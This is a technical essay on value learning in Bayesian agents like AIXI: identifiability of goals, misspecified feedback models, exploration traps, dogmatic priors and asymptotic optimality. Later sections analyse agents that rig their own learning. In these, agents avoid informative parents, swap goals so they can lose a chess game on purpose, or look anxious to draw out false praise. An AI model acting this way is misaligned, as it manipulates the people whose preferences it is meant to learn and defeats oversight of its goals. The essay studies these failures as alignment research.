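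A value learner's percepts are not independent, since they depend on the history and on the learner's actions. But the proof uses independence only to show that the infinite data determine the parameter. *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) states the theorem with the assumption that some rule recovers the parameter, and this version suits a value learner. If some rule recovers the goal from the infinite history, the learner identifies its goal, for almost every goal under its prior. The converse also holds, because if a learner always identifies its goal, the rule can be to choose the goal whose posterior probability tends to 1. No such rule exists if the learner only watches the person make drinks in the morning.

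The theorem covers only "almost every goal under its prior", so it can hold even if the agent's prior rules out the true goal. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent that is certain from the start that a parameter is 0. The agent will never learn any other value, but the theorem still holds because the prior gives all other values probability 0. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions rare. With finitely many unknown numbers and a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume.

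He concedes that we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given parameter is an exception. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) also calls this the theorem's major drawback. David Freedman showed in 1963 that with infinitely many unknown numbers, the set of exceptions can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible. His result matters for value learning because specifying a utility function on all histories can take infinitely many numbers.

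*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) remarks that Doob's guarantee may be all that a Bayesian requires, but that a frequentist demands more. The designers of a value learner are in the frequentist's position. They want it to work for the person it serves, and a guarantee that it works for nearly everyone its prior could have generated gives them little assurance of that.

A countable class of hypotheses removes this difficulty, because the exceptions together have prior probability 0 and so can't include a pair with positive prior probability. Suppose the learner's policy is fixed and the true pair (μ, u₀) has positive prior probability. Then the posterior probability of u₀ approaches 1 with true probability 1 if and only if every pair with a *wrong* goal and positive prior probability gives infinite histories a distribution that is mutually singular with the true one.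 This is because the combined odds of the wrong goals relative to the true pair always converge, and their limit is 0 with true probability 1 exactly when no part of the wrong pairs' probability overlaps with the true distribution. Pairs with the right goal and a wrong environment don't affect this condition.

### A thank-you button

To see what such evidence looks like, give the tea drinker a button for saying thank you. After each afternoon drink, the person presses it with probability 0.6 if the drink was the one they prefer and 0.4 otherwise, independently each time, and the agent knows this. Suppose Y, which starts with odds of 1:4 on "prefers tea", serves tea on 100 afternoons and the person presses the button 60 times. The odds are multiplied by

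(0.6/0.4)⁶⁰ · (0.4/0.6)⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325,

which takes Y to about 830:1. Its probability for the wrong goal is now 0.0012, so the goal gap is at most 0.0012. A hundred mornings of watching the person make drinks had no effect on the same odds.

Left to itself, Y would start with coffee, but here that does no harm. Forty presses after 100 coffees favour tea exactly as strongly as 60 presses after 100 teas. Y switches to tea as soon as it has seen four more signs for tea than against it, which takes 20 afternoons on average if the person prefers tea. (With other signals, the agent's choice of drink can decide whether it gets any evidence at all.)

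QuantEcon notes that sequences of flips from coins with different biases are mutually singular, because the long-run frequency of heads recovers the bias. The same is true of the button. If Y serves tea forever, the person presses it after either 60% or 40% of the teas, and no infinite record fits both rates.

Even when two goals predict different data, Y needs evidence that keeps coming and doesn't fade too quickly to tell them apart. If the person used the button only on the first afternoon, one press would multiply the odds by 1.5, and the odds would never change again. Suppose instead that the person gradually loses interest in the button, so that on afternoon t they press it with probability 0.5 + δₜ after the preferred drink and 0.5 − δₜ after the other. By Kakutani's criterion, Y identifies the preference if and only if the sum of δₜ² over all afternoons is infinite. With δₜ = 0.1/√t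 the sum is infinite, so Y eventually succeeds, though extremely slowly. With δₜ = 0.1/t the sum is finite. Infinitely many afternoons then add only about 0.13 to the expected logarithm of the odds, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.14, so Y will probably serve coffee forever.

### When the link is wrong

The odds of 830:1 depend on the assumption that people press the button more often after the drink they prefer. The chess program in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* relies on a stronger assumption, that each observed reward is the true utility. That is safe only if nothing has tampered with the reward signal, and Everitt and Hutter have to justify this separately.

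Suppose instead that the person is polite, and presses with probability 0.6 after a drink they would rather not have had and 0.4 after one they like. If this person prefers coffee, they press after about 60 of 100 teas, and Y ends up with odds of 830:1 that they prefer tea. After 1,000 teas and 600 presses, the evidence favours tea by a factor of about 10³⁵. Y still predicts a press with probability 0.6, which is exactly right, so the error doesn't show in its forecasts.

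In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that we can't realistically expect a model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences to be free of errors. He therefore asks whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, or whether a slight error can ruin the inference.

Both can happen with the button. Suppose the person actually presses with probability a after the preferred drink and b after the other, while Y still assumes 0.6 and 0.4 and always serves tea. Each press multiplies Y's odds on tea by 1.5, and each time the person doesn't press, the odds are divided by 1.5. In the long run, Y therefore concludes "tea" if the person presses more than half of the time and "coffee" if they press less. This is correct both for people who prefer tea and for people who prefer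 coffee if b < 0.5 < a. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.45, Y still identifies the goal, although its forecasts stay wrong. Someone who thanks people readily might have a = 0.7 and b = 0.55. If this person prefers coffee, they press after about 55 of 100 teas, which multiplies the odds on tea by about 58, so Y wrongly concludes "tea" because b is above 0.5.

A learner could avoid this mistake by assuming only that a is greater than b, without fixing either rate. It could then serve each drink many times and compare how often the person thanks it for each. That works for people who thank readily and for people who rarely thank anyone, but the polite person still fools it.

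The learner could also be uncertain about the link itself. Suppose Y assigns a 10% probability to a person being polite in this way, whichever drink they prefer. If presses follow 60% of the teas, two explanations remain: a sincere tea drinker, with prior probability 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18, and a polite coffee drinker, with 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08. Both predict the same presses, so once Y's probability for "prefers tea" has risen from 0.2 to 0.69, more presses won't change it. Y's uncertainty about the link prevents false certainty but also limits what Y can learn.

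### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Even with the right link, unlimited data may fit many reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how many fit and when this ambiguity matters. They represent a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the unlimited data it would produce, and the intended use, such as finding the best policies, as another function g. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result in use, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

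Their setting is simpler than the general one. The next state depends only on the current state and action, the discounting is geometric with rate γ, and a reward R(s, a, s′) depends on a state, an action and the next state. If the only aim is to find the best policy in one such environment, two ambiguities are harmless. The first is *positive rescaling*, which multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. The second is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and define

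R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the discounted sum over a history, the term γΦ(s′) at each step cancels the term −Φ(s) at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the order of the policies doesn't change.

The remaining ambiguity depends on what the learner observes. The table gives some of the results of Skalse and colleagues.

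| Unlimited data | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Noisy choices, with better actions exponentially more probable | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
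| Error-free comparisons of such stretches | Those same rewards and positive rescaling, and in some environments any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |

A learner can infer more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. In the noise model Skalse and colleagues use, someone who picks the better of two options 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 picks it 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The learner can therefore infer the size of the difference from how often the person picks the better option, whereas it could learn only the order of the options from someone who never errs. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, which is again an assumption about the link.

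The harmless ambiguities can become harmful in several ways. Rescaling matters once the learner averages over goals. If a coffee goal has probability 0.6 and a tea goal 0.4, halving the scale of the coffee goal makes the learner switch from coffee to tea, although a person with either version of the coffee goal would make the same choices. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because it changes the value of every policy under a goal by the same amount. (Both still enlarge the goal gap, which measures errors in estimates and not in rankings.)

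Shaping becomes harmful if the discount rate changes. Suppose a person sits in a pleasant room, where each step has reward 0.05, and could leave for good and get nothing. Take Φ = 1 for the room and 0 outside, with γ = 0.9. The shaped reward is then −0.05 for each step in the room and −1 for leaving. At γ = 0.9 the two reward functions agree:

| | True reward: stay | True reward: leave | Shaped reward: stay | Shaped reward: leave |
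|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

An agent that learned the shaped reward from an impatient person and then planned with more patience would walk out of the room.

A change in how the world works can do more damage. Imagine a drinks machine with one button that gives tea or coffee with equal probability. A person's decision to use it depends only on the average reward of the two outcomes. Rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, 0 and 1, or 10 and −9 all average 0.5, so the agent can't tell from the person's decisions which rewards are right. If the agent then faces a machine that gives tea 90% of the time, the averages become 0.9, 0.1 and 8.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, the average rewards in the new one can be anything, however much the agent learned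 in the old one. The theorem covers every data source that can be computed from the expected returns of actions. But it requires rewards that depend on the next state, and the agent could avoid the problem in this example by asking the person to compare a cup of tea with a cup of coffee directly.

Knowing only which policy is best is also not enough if that policy is out of reach. Suppose tea has reward 1, water has 0 and coffee has some c between them. Tea is best whatever c is, but coffee beats a coin toss between tea and water only if c exceeds 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper with the same title as Skalse's thesis, proves that, except in an environment with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions with the same best actions that rank the other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues conclude that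 a designer may want to preserve the whole ranking, since learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

Changes of environment also supply the missing evidence, if the learner sees them in time. A patient person with the same goal would stay in the room, which rules out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if people choose noisily in a known way, observing them under two suitably different environments or discount rates determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for determining the reward from two experts who differ only in their discount rates. If the learner can choose which environments to watch someone in, it may need only a few. Amin and Singh give an algorithm that determines a reward on d states to within ε, using a number of environments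 that grows only as log(d/ε). All three results require the right model of how people choose.

### From rough alignment to full alignment

Some people expect a value learner to correct its own goals. A comment on *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, Wyeth's list of research problems, suggests a version of AIXI with Bayesian uncertainty over utility functions as well as environments. Such an agent might converge "from rough-alignment to alignment", coming to want what people want without anyone first having to write down human values exactly. Wyeth replied that the attempt he had cited at learning a utility function mostly postpones the problem.

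*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* makes the argument at greater length. It claims that value learners have a basin of attraction, a region of starting points from which they all move to full alignment. The post adds the condition that the agent's reasoning about utility functions doesn't "somehow fail to converge to the correct answer".

The results above show that the initial goal posterior doesn't need to be roughly right if the evidence can identify the goal. If the true pair has positive prior probability and every wrong goal predicts mutually singular data, the learner identifies its goal from any starting odds. If Y gave "prefers tea" odds of one to a billion, evidence from the button would raise them to better than even in about 260 afternoons on average. If the conditions fail, a good start doesn't help much. Without the button, an agent that starts at 0.9 for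 the right reading stays at 0.9. An agent that trusts the button and is correctly 99% sure that a polite person prefers coffee will come to believe the person prefers tea, and serve it.

The link the agent assumes between evidence and goals has to be roughly right. When b < 0.5 < a, an agent with inaccurate press rates can still identify the goal exactly, which gives the suggestion some support. A crude account of how people express their preferences might therefore be enough. But outside that range, more data only makes the agent more confident in the wrong goal.

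The post also points to the enormous amount of evidence available, including people's writings, their decisions and their later regrets. More sources help if they go wrong in different ways. Suppose three signals, each with a 10% chance of being reversed by politeness, all favour tea. If the reversals are independent, Y's odds go from 1:4 to

(0.2 · 0.9³) : (0.8 · 0.1³) ≈ 182:1.

If politeness reverses either all three or none, Y returns to 0.69. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within a single environment. How much varied human evidence helps therefore depends on how independent its distortions are, and the learner needs assumptions about that independence too.

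There may also be no single right goal to converge to. In the comments on *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a reader asks what the agent should do if the ideal goal doesn't exist. The reply is that an agent far from two slightly different ideals can move closer to both, and has to choose only when the paths to them diverge. That seems right, but Bayesian updating can't make the choice. If both ideals fit all the evidence equally well, their odds stay the same as in the prior.

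*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) doubts that an agent's model of human values would converge at all as the agent's history grows, because humanity keeps changing and the universe has far more states than an agent could observe in a trillion years. The first reason is not decisive, because a fixed goal can assign different utilities to different histories and so allow for people who change their minds. The second is harder to answer, because two goals may differ only about situations that never arise while the agent is learning, in which case the button gives the agent no way to distinguish them.

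## What if the agent's own choices decide what it learns?

The thank-you button gave Y evidence whichever drink Y served. Now suppose the button is on the teapot, so the person can press it only after tea. Y starts out 80% sure that the person prefers coffee. Serving tea for long enough would reveal the preference, but an afternoon of tea has an expected utility of 0.2, against 0.8 for coffee, and a single press changes the odds only by a factor of 1.5. With geometric discounting at 0.9, serving coffee every afternoon is the best policy by Y's estimate. Y then never sees a press and never expects one, so all its forecasts are right. If the person prefers tea, Y will keep estimating the utility of each afternoon at 0.8 when it is actually 0.

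Y could tell the two readings of the person's behaviour apart by serving tea for a few weeks, but it chooses not to. It had no such option when it could only watch the person make drinks in the morning.

### Forecasts about actions the agent never takes

Suppose two environments give every percept the same probability as long as the agent follows its policy, but differ after the first deviation. Until the agent deviates, its percepts can't change the odds between the environments, or between any goals that the prior ties to them.

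The theorems about merging and about values are *on-policy*, meaning they concern the actions the agent takes. To choose well, the agent also needs *off-policy* estimates of what would happen if it acted differently, and these may stay wrong. The errors that survive are mostly pessimistic, because the agent will try an action it overrates and discover the mistake, but won't try one it underrates.

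### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would still be asymptotically optimal on average, meaning that in every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best attainable value over all steps so far would approach 0. Orseau refuted this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

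For example, an agent that wants coins might have two machines. The left one pays 0.5 at every step. The right one pays nothing at first, but at some step k it may start to pay 1 per step forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the right machine never starting and probability 1/(2k(k+1)) to its starting at step k. If the agent tries the right machine at step s and gets nothing, its probability that the machine will ever pay becomes 1/(s+2) and stays there until the next try.

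With a discount factor of 0.9, finding a machine that pays is worth at most 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 more than staying on the left. If the right machine never pays, the next try loses at least 0.5. Trying again is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the machine will ever pay is above 1/11. After a failed try at step 10 or later, that probability is at most 1/12, so the agent never tries again. If the machine starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent has already stopped trying it, and collects 0.5 per step forever instead of 1.

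The same thing can happen in any class of environments that is rich enough. Whenever an agent stops exploring in one environment, there is another that matches it until then and afterwards rewards an action the agent no longer takes. The agent receives the same percepts in both, so it acts the same way in both. Orseau extends the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, that is, one that only Bayes' rule ever changes. (Deliberate exploration can repair the gap, at least for an agent with a bounded horizon, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves.)

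### A prior that forbids every deviation

In the example with two machines, the agent loses half the attainable value. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor.

Take any policy π that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, and any mixture ξ of the kind AIXI uses. Define an environment ν as follows. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the first deviation on, the reward is 0 forever. This environment belongs to AIXI's own class of hypotheses, so a designer can give it a large prior weight. For some small ε, let the new mixture be

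ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

(The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Dividing both by their sum would not change the agent's behaviour.) Every environment that had a positive prior probability under ξ still has one, so the agent keeps its grain of truth.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The posterior probability of ν therefore stays at 1/(1+ε), which is about 0.99 if ε = 0.01. Continuing with π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ. Deviating is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its estimated value is at most

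ε/(1+ε) ≈ 0.0099.

The action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one whenever π's expected value under ξ is more than 0.01. If π is the policy of doing nothing, an agent with this prior will do nothing forever, unless the value it expects from doing nothing falls to 0.01 or below. Its forecasts are the same as those of an agent with the original prior, so they merge with the truth, and it comes to estimate the value of doing nothing correctly. But because it never tries anything else, it never receives evidence against its belief that any other action would be a disaster.

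Even that way out can disappear if the agent cares only about a finite number of steps. It can then meet only finitely many histories, so a designer can choose ε below the smallest expected value of π under ξ after any of them. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every policy, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy for its whole life.

Prediction is much less sensitive to the prior. Changing the programming language changes the number of errors that a predictor based on program length makes on a deterministic sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI's behaviour. Their result also undermines a well-known definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its value under a mixture over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest score under one choice of language, but under another the same agent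 scores close to 0 and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

A prior much milder than 99% certainty of ruin can stop an agent from exploring if it is already doing well, so the problem remains even if nobody would build an agent that sure of ruin. If the posterior probability of ν is q, deviating is worth at most 1 − q. At q = 0.1, that is 0.9, so an agent whose policy π is worth 0.95 will not try anything else. The agent is right to stay put if every deviation really carries a 10% risk of permanent ruin, but otherwise it may be making a mistake. It cannot find out whether the risk is real by following π, however long it does so.

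A value learner can also avoid exploring because of its beliefs about the goal instead of the environment. Suppose one candidate goal agrees with the true one as long as the agent follows π, but gives utility 0 to every step after the first deviation. With enough weight on that candidate, the learner never deviates, even if it knows exactly how the world would respond. An accidental deviation would remove the obstacle for both agents. AIXI would receive a positive reward, which rules out ν. The value learner doesn't observe utility, so it may go on believing that every later step has utility 0. But that candidate now scores all futures alike, so the learner's choices depend only on the other candidates.

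### Learning traps without the threat of ruin

Since the 1970s, economists have studied rational agents that stop learning. In their models, an agent can stop even when it fears no disaster. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2012) consider a Bayesian agent that chooses from a continuous range of actions. One action is uninformative because every hypothesis predicts the same outcomes for it. They show that the agent's choices can approach this action while its beliefs approach permanent doubt about which hypothesis is true.

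For example, suppose a shop offers one item a day. At price p, a customer buys it with probability 0.5 − b(p − 1), and the seller doesn't know whether b is 0.7 or 0.3. At a price of 1, the customer buys with probability 0.5 in either case, so the seller learns nothing about b from sales at that price. A seller who cares only about today's revenue and considers both values of b equally likely will charge 1.

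If the seller starts with probability 0.6 on b = 0.7, the best price for today is about 0.963. A sale raises the probability to 0.607, and a day without a sale lowers it to 0.593. The closer the probability is to 0.5, the closer the price is to 1 and the less the seller learns each day. Near 0.5, each day increases or decreases the probability's distance from 0.5 by about 8%. One increase and one decrease together leave that distance 0.64% smaller, so the probability tends to drift towards 0.5 without ever crossing it.

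The seller's probability that b is 0.7 is a martingale, and it can settle only at 0.5 or at 1. Its final value must average 0.6, so it ends at 1 with probability 0.2 and at 0.5 with probability 0.8. It always settles at 0.5 if b is 0.3, and it does so two times out of three if b is 0.7. Once it settles there, the seller charges 1, correctly expects half of the customers to buy, and never learns which demand curve it faces. The loss is modest in this example. If b is 0.3, the best price is about 1.33, which brings in 0.533 a day instead of 0.5.

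A seller who cared about the future would have a reason to experiment. Loertscher and McLennan prove that such traps can persist despite this incentive, for any finite number of hypotheses, if the discount factor is positive but small enough, which excludes very patient agents. Their theorem also requires the logarithm of the distance between the belief and the trap to fall on average when the belief is near the trap. This condition can fail with three or more hypotheses, because evidence may then move the belief sideways instead of towards the trap or away from it.

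The seller can make the loss from an experiment as small as it likes by changing the price only a little. When an agent has only a few separate options, as in the example with two machines, the loss from a single experiment may have a minimum size, and the agent may decide that the answer isn't worth it.

### The price of asking

Suppose an agent serves a person a drink every morning and is 80% sure that the person prefers coffee. The right drink has utility 1 and the wrong one has utility 0. The agent can ask once which drink the person prefers and will get a truthful answer, but asking lowers utility by 3, perhaps because the person hates being disturbed.

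If the agent doesn't ask, it serves coffee and expects 0.8 a morning. If it asks, it gets 1 every morning. With a discount factor of γ, asking therefore gains

0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Gain from asking | What the agent does | Mornings that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | Never asks | 44 |
| 0.99 | 20 | Asks at once | 459 |

At 0.9, the agent faces the same decision every morning with the same beliefs, so it never asks. There is a 20% chance that it serves the wrong drink forever. Evidence that would show which drink is right exists, and the agent understands exactly what it would learn from it.

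More generally, the agent asks only if its probability of being wrong exceeds 3(1 − γ). This threshold is 0.3 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 0.03 when γ is 0.99. Even the more patient agent won't ask if it is 98% sure, so it may also keep the wrong goal forever, though this is less likely.

Discounting makes values easier to estimate, but it also weakens the agent's motive to learn its goal. The first agent needs good forecasts over only 44 mornings to estimate its values to within about 0.01, but it never learns which goal those values should be based on. The second agent has to forecast ten times as far ahead, but it does ask about its goal. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a large enough penalty for asking will stop an agent from asking while it is still uncertain about its goal.

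With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), under which the agent's horizon keeps growing, no fixed penalty for asking has this effect. At step t, all the remaining steps together weigh t + 1 times as much as the present one, so the gain from asking grows without limit. The agent in the example does best by asking at step 28 or 29, which are equally good. But under these weights, an agent whose forecasts merge only weakly with the truth may never estimate values correctly. An agent with a grain of truth avoids this dilemma because its forecasts merge strongly, so it can be patient and still estimate values correctly. The dilemma is more serious for weaker predictors, such as those a computer could run.

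### Choosing what to want

These agents avoid evidence because they would lose more by gathering it than they would gain. An agent may also avoid or seek evidence because of what the agent would want afterwards. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that assigns equal probability to two goals, one measured by the number of cakes and the other by the number of deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is right.

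A naive agent continues to give each goal probability 0.5 when it evaluates what it would do after hearing the answer. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which it scores at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths immediately is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is to treat the answer as unrelated to which goal is right. An agent that follows Dewey's rule scores the two futures at 1 and 3, so asking is worth 2 on average. That is more than 1.5, so it asks.

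Dewey's rule doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake", but its learning rule changes the probabilities only when somebody gives the answer. If it asks, it will bake a cake and get 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly divided and gets 1.5 from three deaths, so it refuses to ask.

Armstrong proposes to rule this out with a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal afterwards, on average, must equal the probability it gives now. In the example, asking would raise the probability of the cake goal from 0.5 to 1 for certain, which violates the condition. But he shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. A reliable source would tell it that the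 right goal is the harder one to satisfy. Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder to make, so listening doesn't change either goal's probability on average. But the agent's expected utility is 1.5 if it remains ignorant and 1 if it listens, so it avoids the source. The equality must therefore also hold given any further fact, such as which of the two is easier to make.

In later work, Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average goal that it expects to learn. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", its learning process is riggable. Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both goals, but the child still asks the mother, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues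 prove that every riggable process can lead to a sure loss of this kind, either with the original reward functions or after a suitable relabelling of them.

A learning process can be unriggable and still go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so its goal is the same on average. The agent swaps anyway, because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

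They also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, and treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent learned to avoid them and went straight to the money. It estimated its return at 4.9, but its true return was −0.1. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It estimated its return at 5.2, but the true return was 2.45 because the parents disagree half the time.

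One reply is that a proper Bayesian would do none of this. If there is a fixed fact about which goal is right, and the agent updates on evidence about it by Bayes' rule, its posterior over goals is a martingale, so no action can shift its probabilities in expectation. If it already knows what the answer will be, it has already updated, and asking changes nothing. A learner with a fixed prior over environment-goal pairs satisfies even Armstrong's stronger condition. Evidence also can't lower the agent's expected value if gathering it takes no resources, because the agent could always ignore it and act as before. The agent would therefore avoid evidence only to save the resources needed to gather it.

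This reply seems right for agents of that form, but the expectation is the agent's own, so the guarantee removes a motive for manipulation without making the agent's beliefs true. Suppose an agent is certain that people who praise a drink enjoy it, and notices that they praise any drink when the server looks anxious. It will conclude that an anxious face makes drinks more enjoyable, and will look anxious every morning. It doesn't believe it is influencing what it learns about the person's preferences, but anyone who knows about politeness would see that it is eliciting false praise.

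Designers may also not want a fixed link between environments and goals. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, while a process that nobody can influence requires designers to decide a great deal in advance. They suggest fixing the goal with a counterfactual. For example, an agent could be told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written. The construction works for any learning process, but the agent has to predict what would have happened under a policy it did not follow, and on-policy accuracy doesn't ensure that it predicts this well.

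Armstrong's 2015 paper also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal. Suppose it wants tea and expects a utility of 10 if it keeps that goal, but only 4, measured by the new goal, if it switches to wanting coffee. The design adds 6 at the moment of the switch, so the agent has nothing to gain by causing or preventing it. It pursues tea wholeheartedly until the switch and coffee afterwards. But it would sacrifice anything it might want later for a tiny gain now. It also doesn't want to learn, so somebody else has to make sure the sequence of goals ends at the right one.

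### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as coming from outside the world it models. An agent that also predicts its own actions might understand its situation better. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct version of such an agent, *joint AIXI*, which uses a universal mixture to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence.

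Learning can fail even in an environment where each reward copies the last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the record of rewards tends to 0, although ordinary AIXI would learn the rule. This can happen because an AIXI-like agent's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so the class contains no true hypothesis about the agent itself (it lacks a "grain of truth"). The proof uses actions chosen by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. A standard way of rescaling the mixture fixes the failure in deterministic environments.

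In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents that do have a grain of truth about themselves. Each hypothesis is a whole *universe* that describes the agent and its surroundings, including any other agents. To make the hypothesis class large enough, the paper uses reflective oracles, which are mathematical devices that let programs reason about other programs with access to the same oracle. The resulting agents can all predict one another at the same time. When agents have a grain of truth, their forecasts of both their percepts and their own actions converge to the truth.

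Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice will cooperate and get 3.

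But accurate forecasts don't ensure that the agents find this out. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to play approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents reach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which policies are optimal given the true similarities.

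Suppose both copies defect in every round, and each believes that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability only 0.2. Each then expects 0.6 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it continues to defect. Both correctly predict that both will defect, but because neither ever cooperates, they never test the belief that keeps them defecting.

Predicting its own actions doesn't help the agent here. If the total variation distance between its forecast and the truth is d for the next action and percept together, and it really takes some action with probability q, then its forecast of the percept given that action is off by at most 2d/q. This bound is 4d for an action it takes half of the time, which vanishes as its forecasts improve, but there is no bound for an action it never takes. The true universe gives probability 0 to the agent's cooperating, so it drops out when the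 agent calculates what would follow if it cooperated. Only false hypotheses contribute to that calculation, and their relative weights come from the prior and from rounds in which both copies defected.

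## How do proofs of asymptotic optimality work, and do they carry over to value learners?

An agent that never serves tea gets no evidence about what would happen if it did. It can get that evidence by sometimes taking actions it considers inferior, and Meulemans and colleagues note that adding such exploration to AIXI alleviates its failures. Proofs show that several agents that explore in the right way come to act as well as they still can in every environment of a very large class. These proofs assume that each percept contains a reward, which a value learner's percepts do not.

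### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

Let Δₜ be the agent's *shortfall* just before step t, meaning the highest value any policy could attain from the current history onwards, minus the value of the agent's own policy. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall approaches 0 in each of them, on the histories the agent produces. Asymptotic optimality has three common versions.

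| Version | Condition in every environment of the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | Δₜ approaches 0 with probability 1. |
| Weak | The average of Δ₁, …, Δₜ approaches 0 with probability 1. |
| In mean | The expectation of Δₜ approaches 0. |

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two machines, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0, that uses the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at those steps is at least 0.1, so it is not optimal in mean. It is still weakly optimal because the mistakes keep getting rarer.

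Conversely, the expected shortfall can approach 0 while the average shortfall over time does not. Suppose that for each n, independently, the shortfall is 1 throughout steps 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 with probability 1/n, and 0 otherwise. The expected shortfall approaches 0. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 infinitely many of these bad stretches occur, and each raises the average shortfall to at least 1/2 by its end.

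All three versions compare the agent's performance with the best it can still attain. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore counts as optimal, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out.

### What an agent without randomness cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments if the discount weights are computable.

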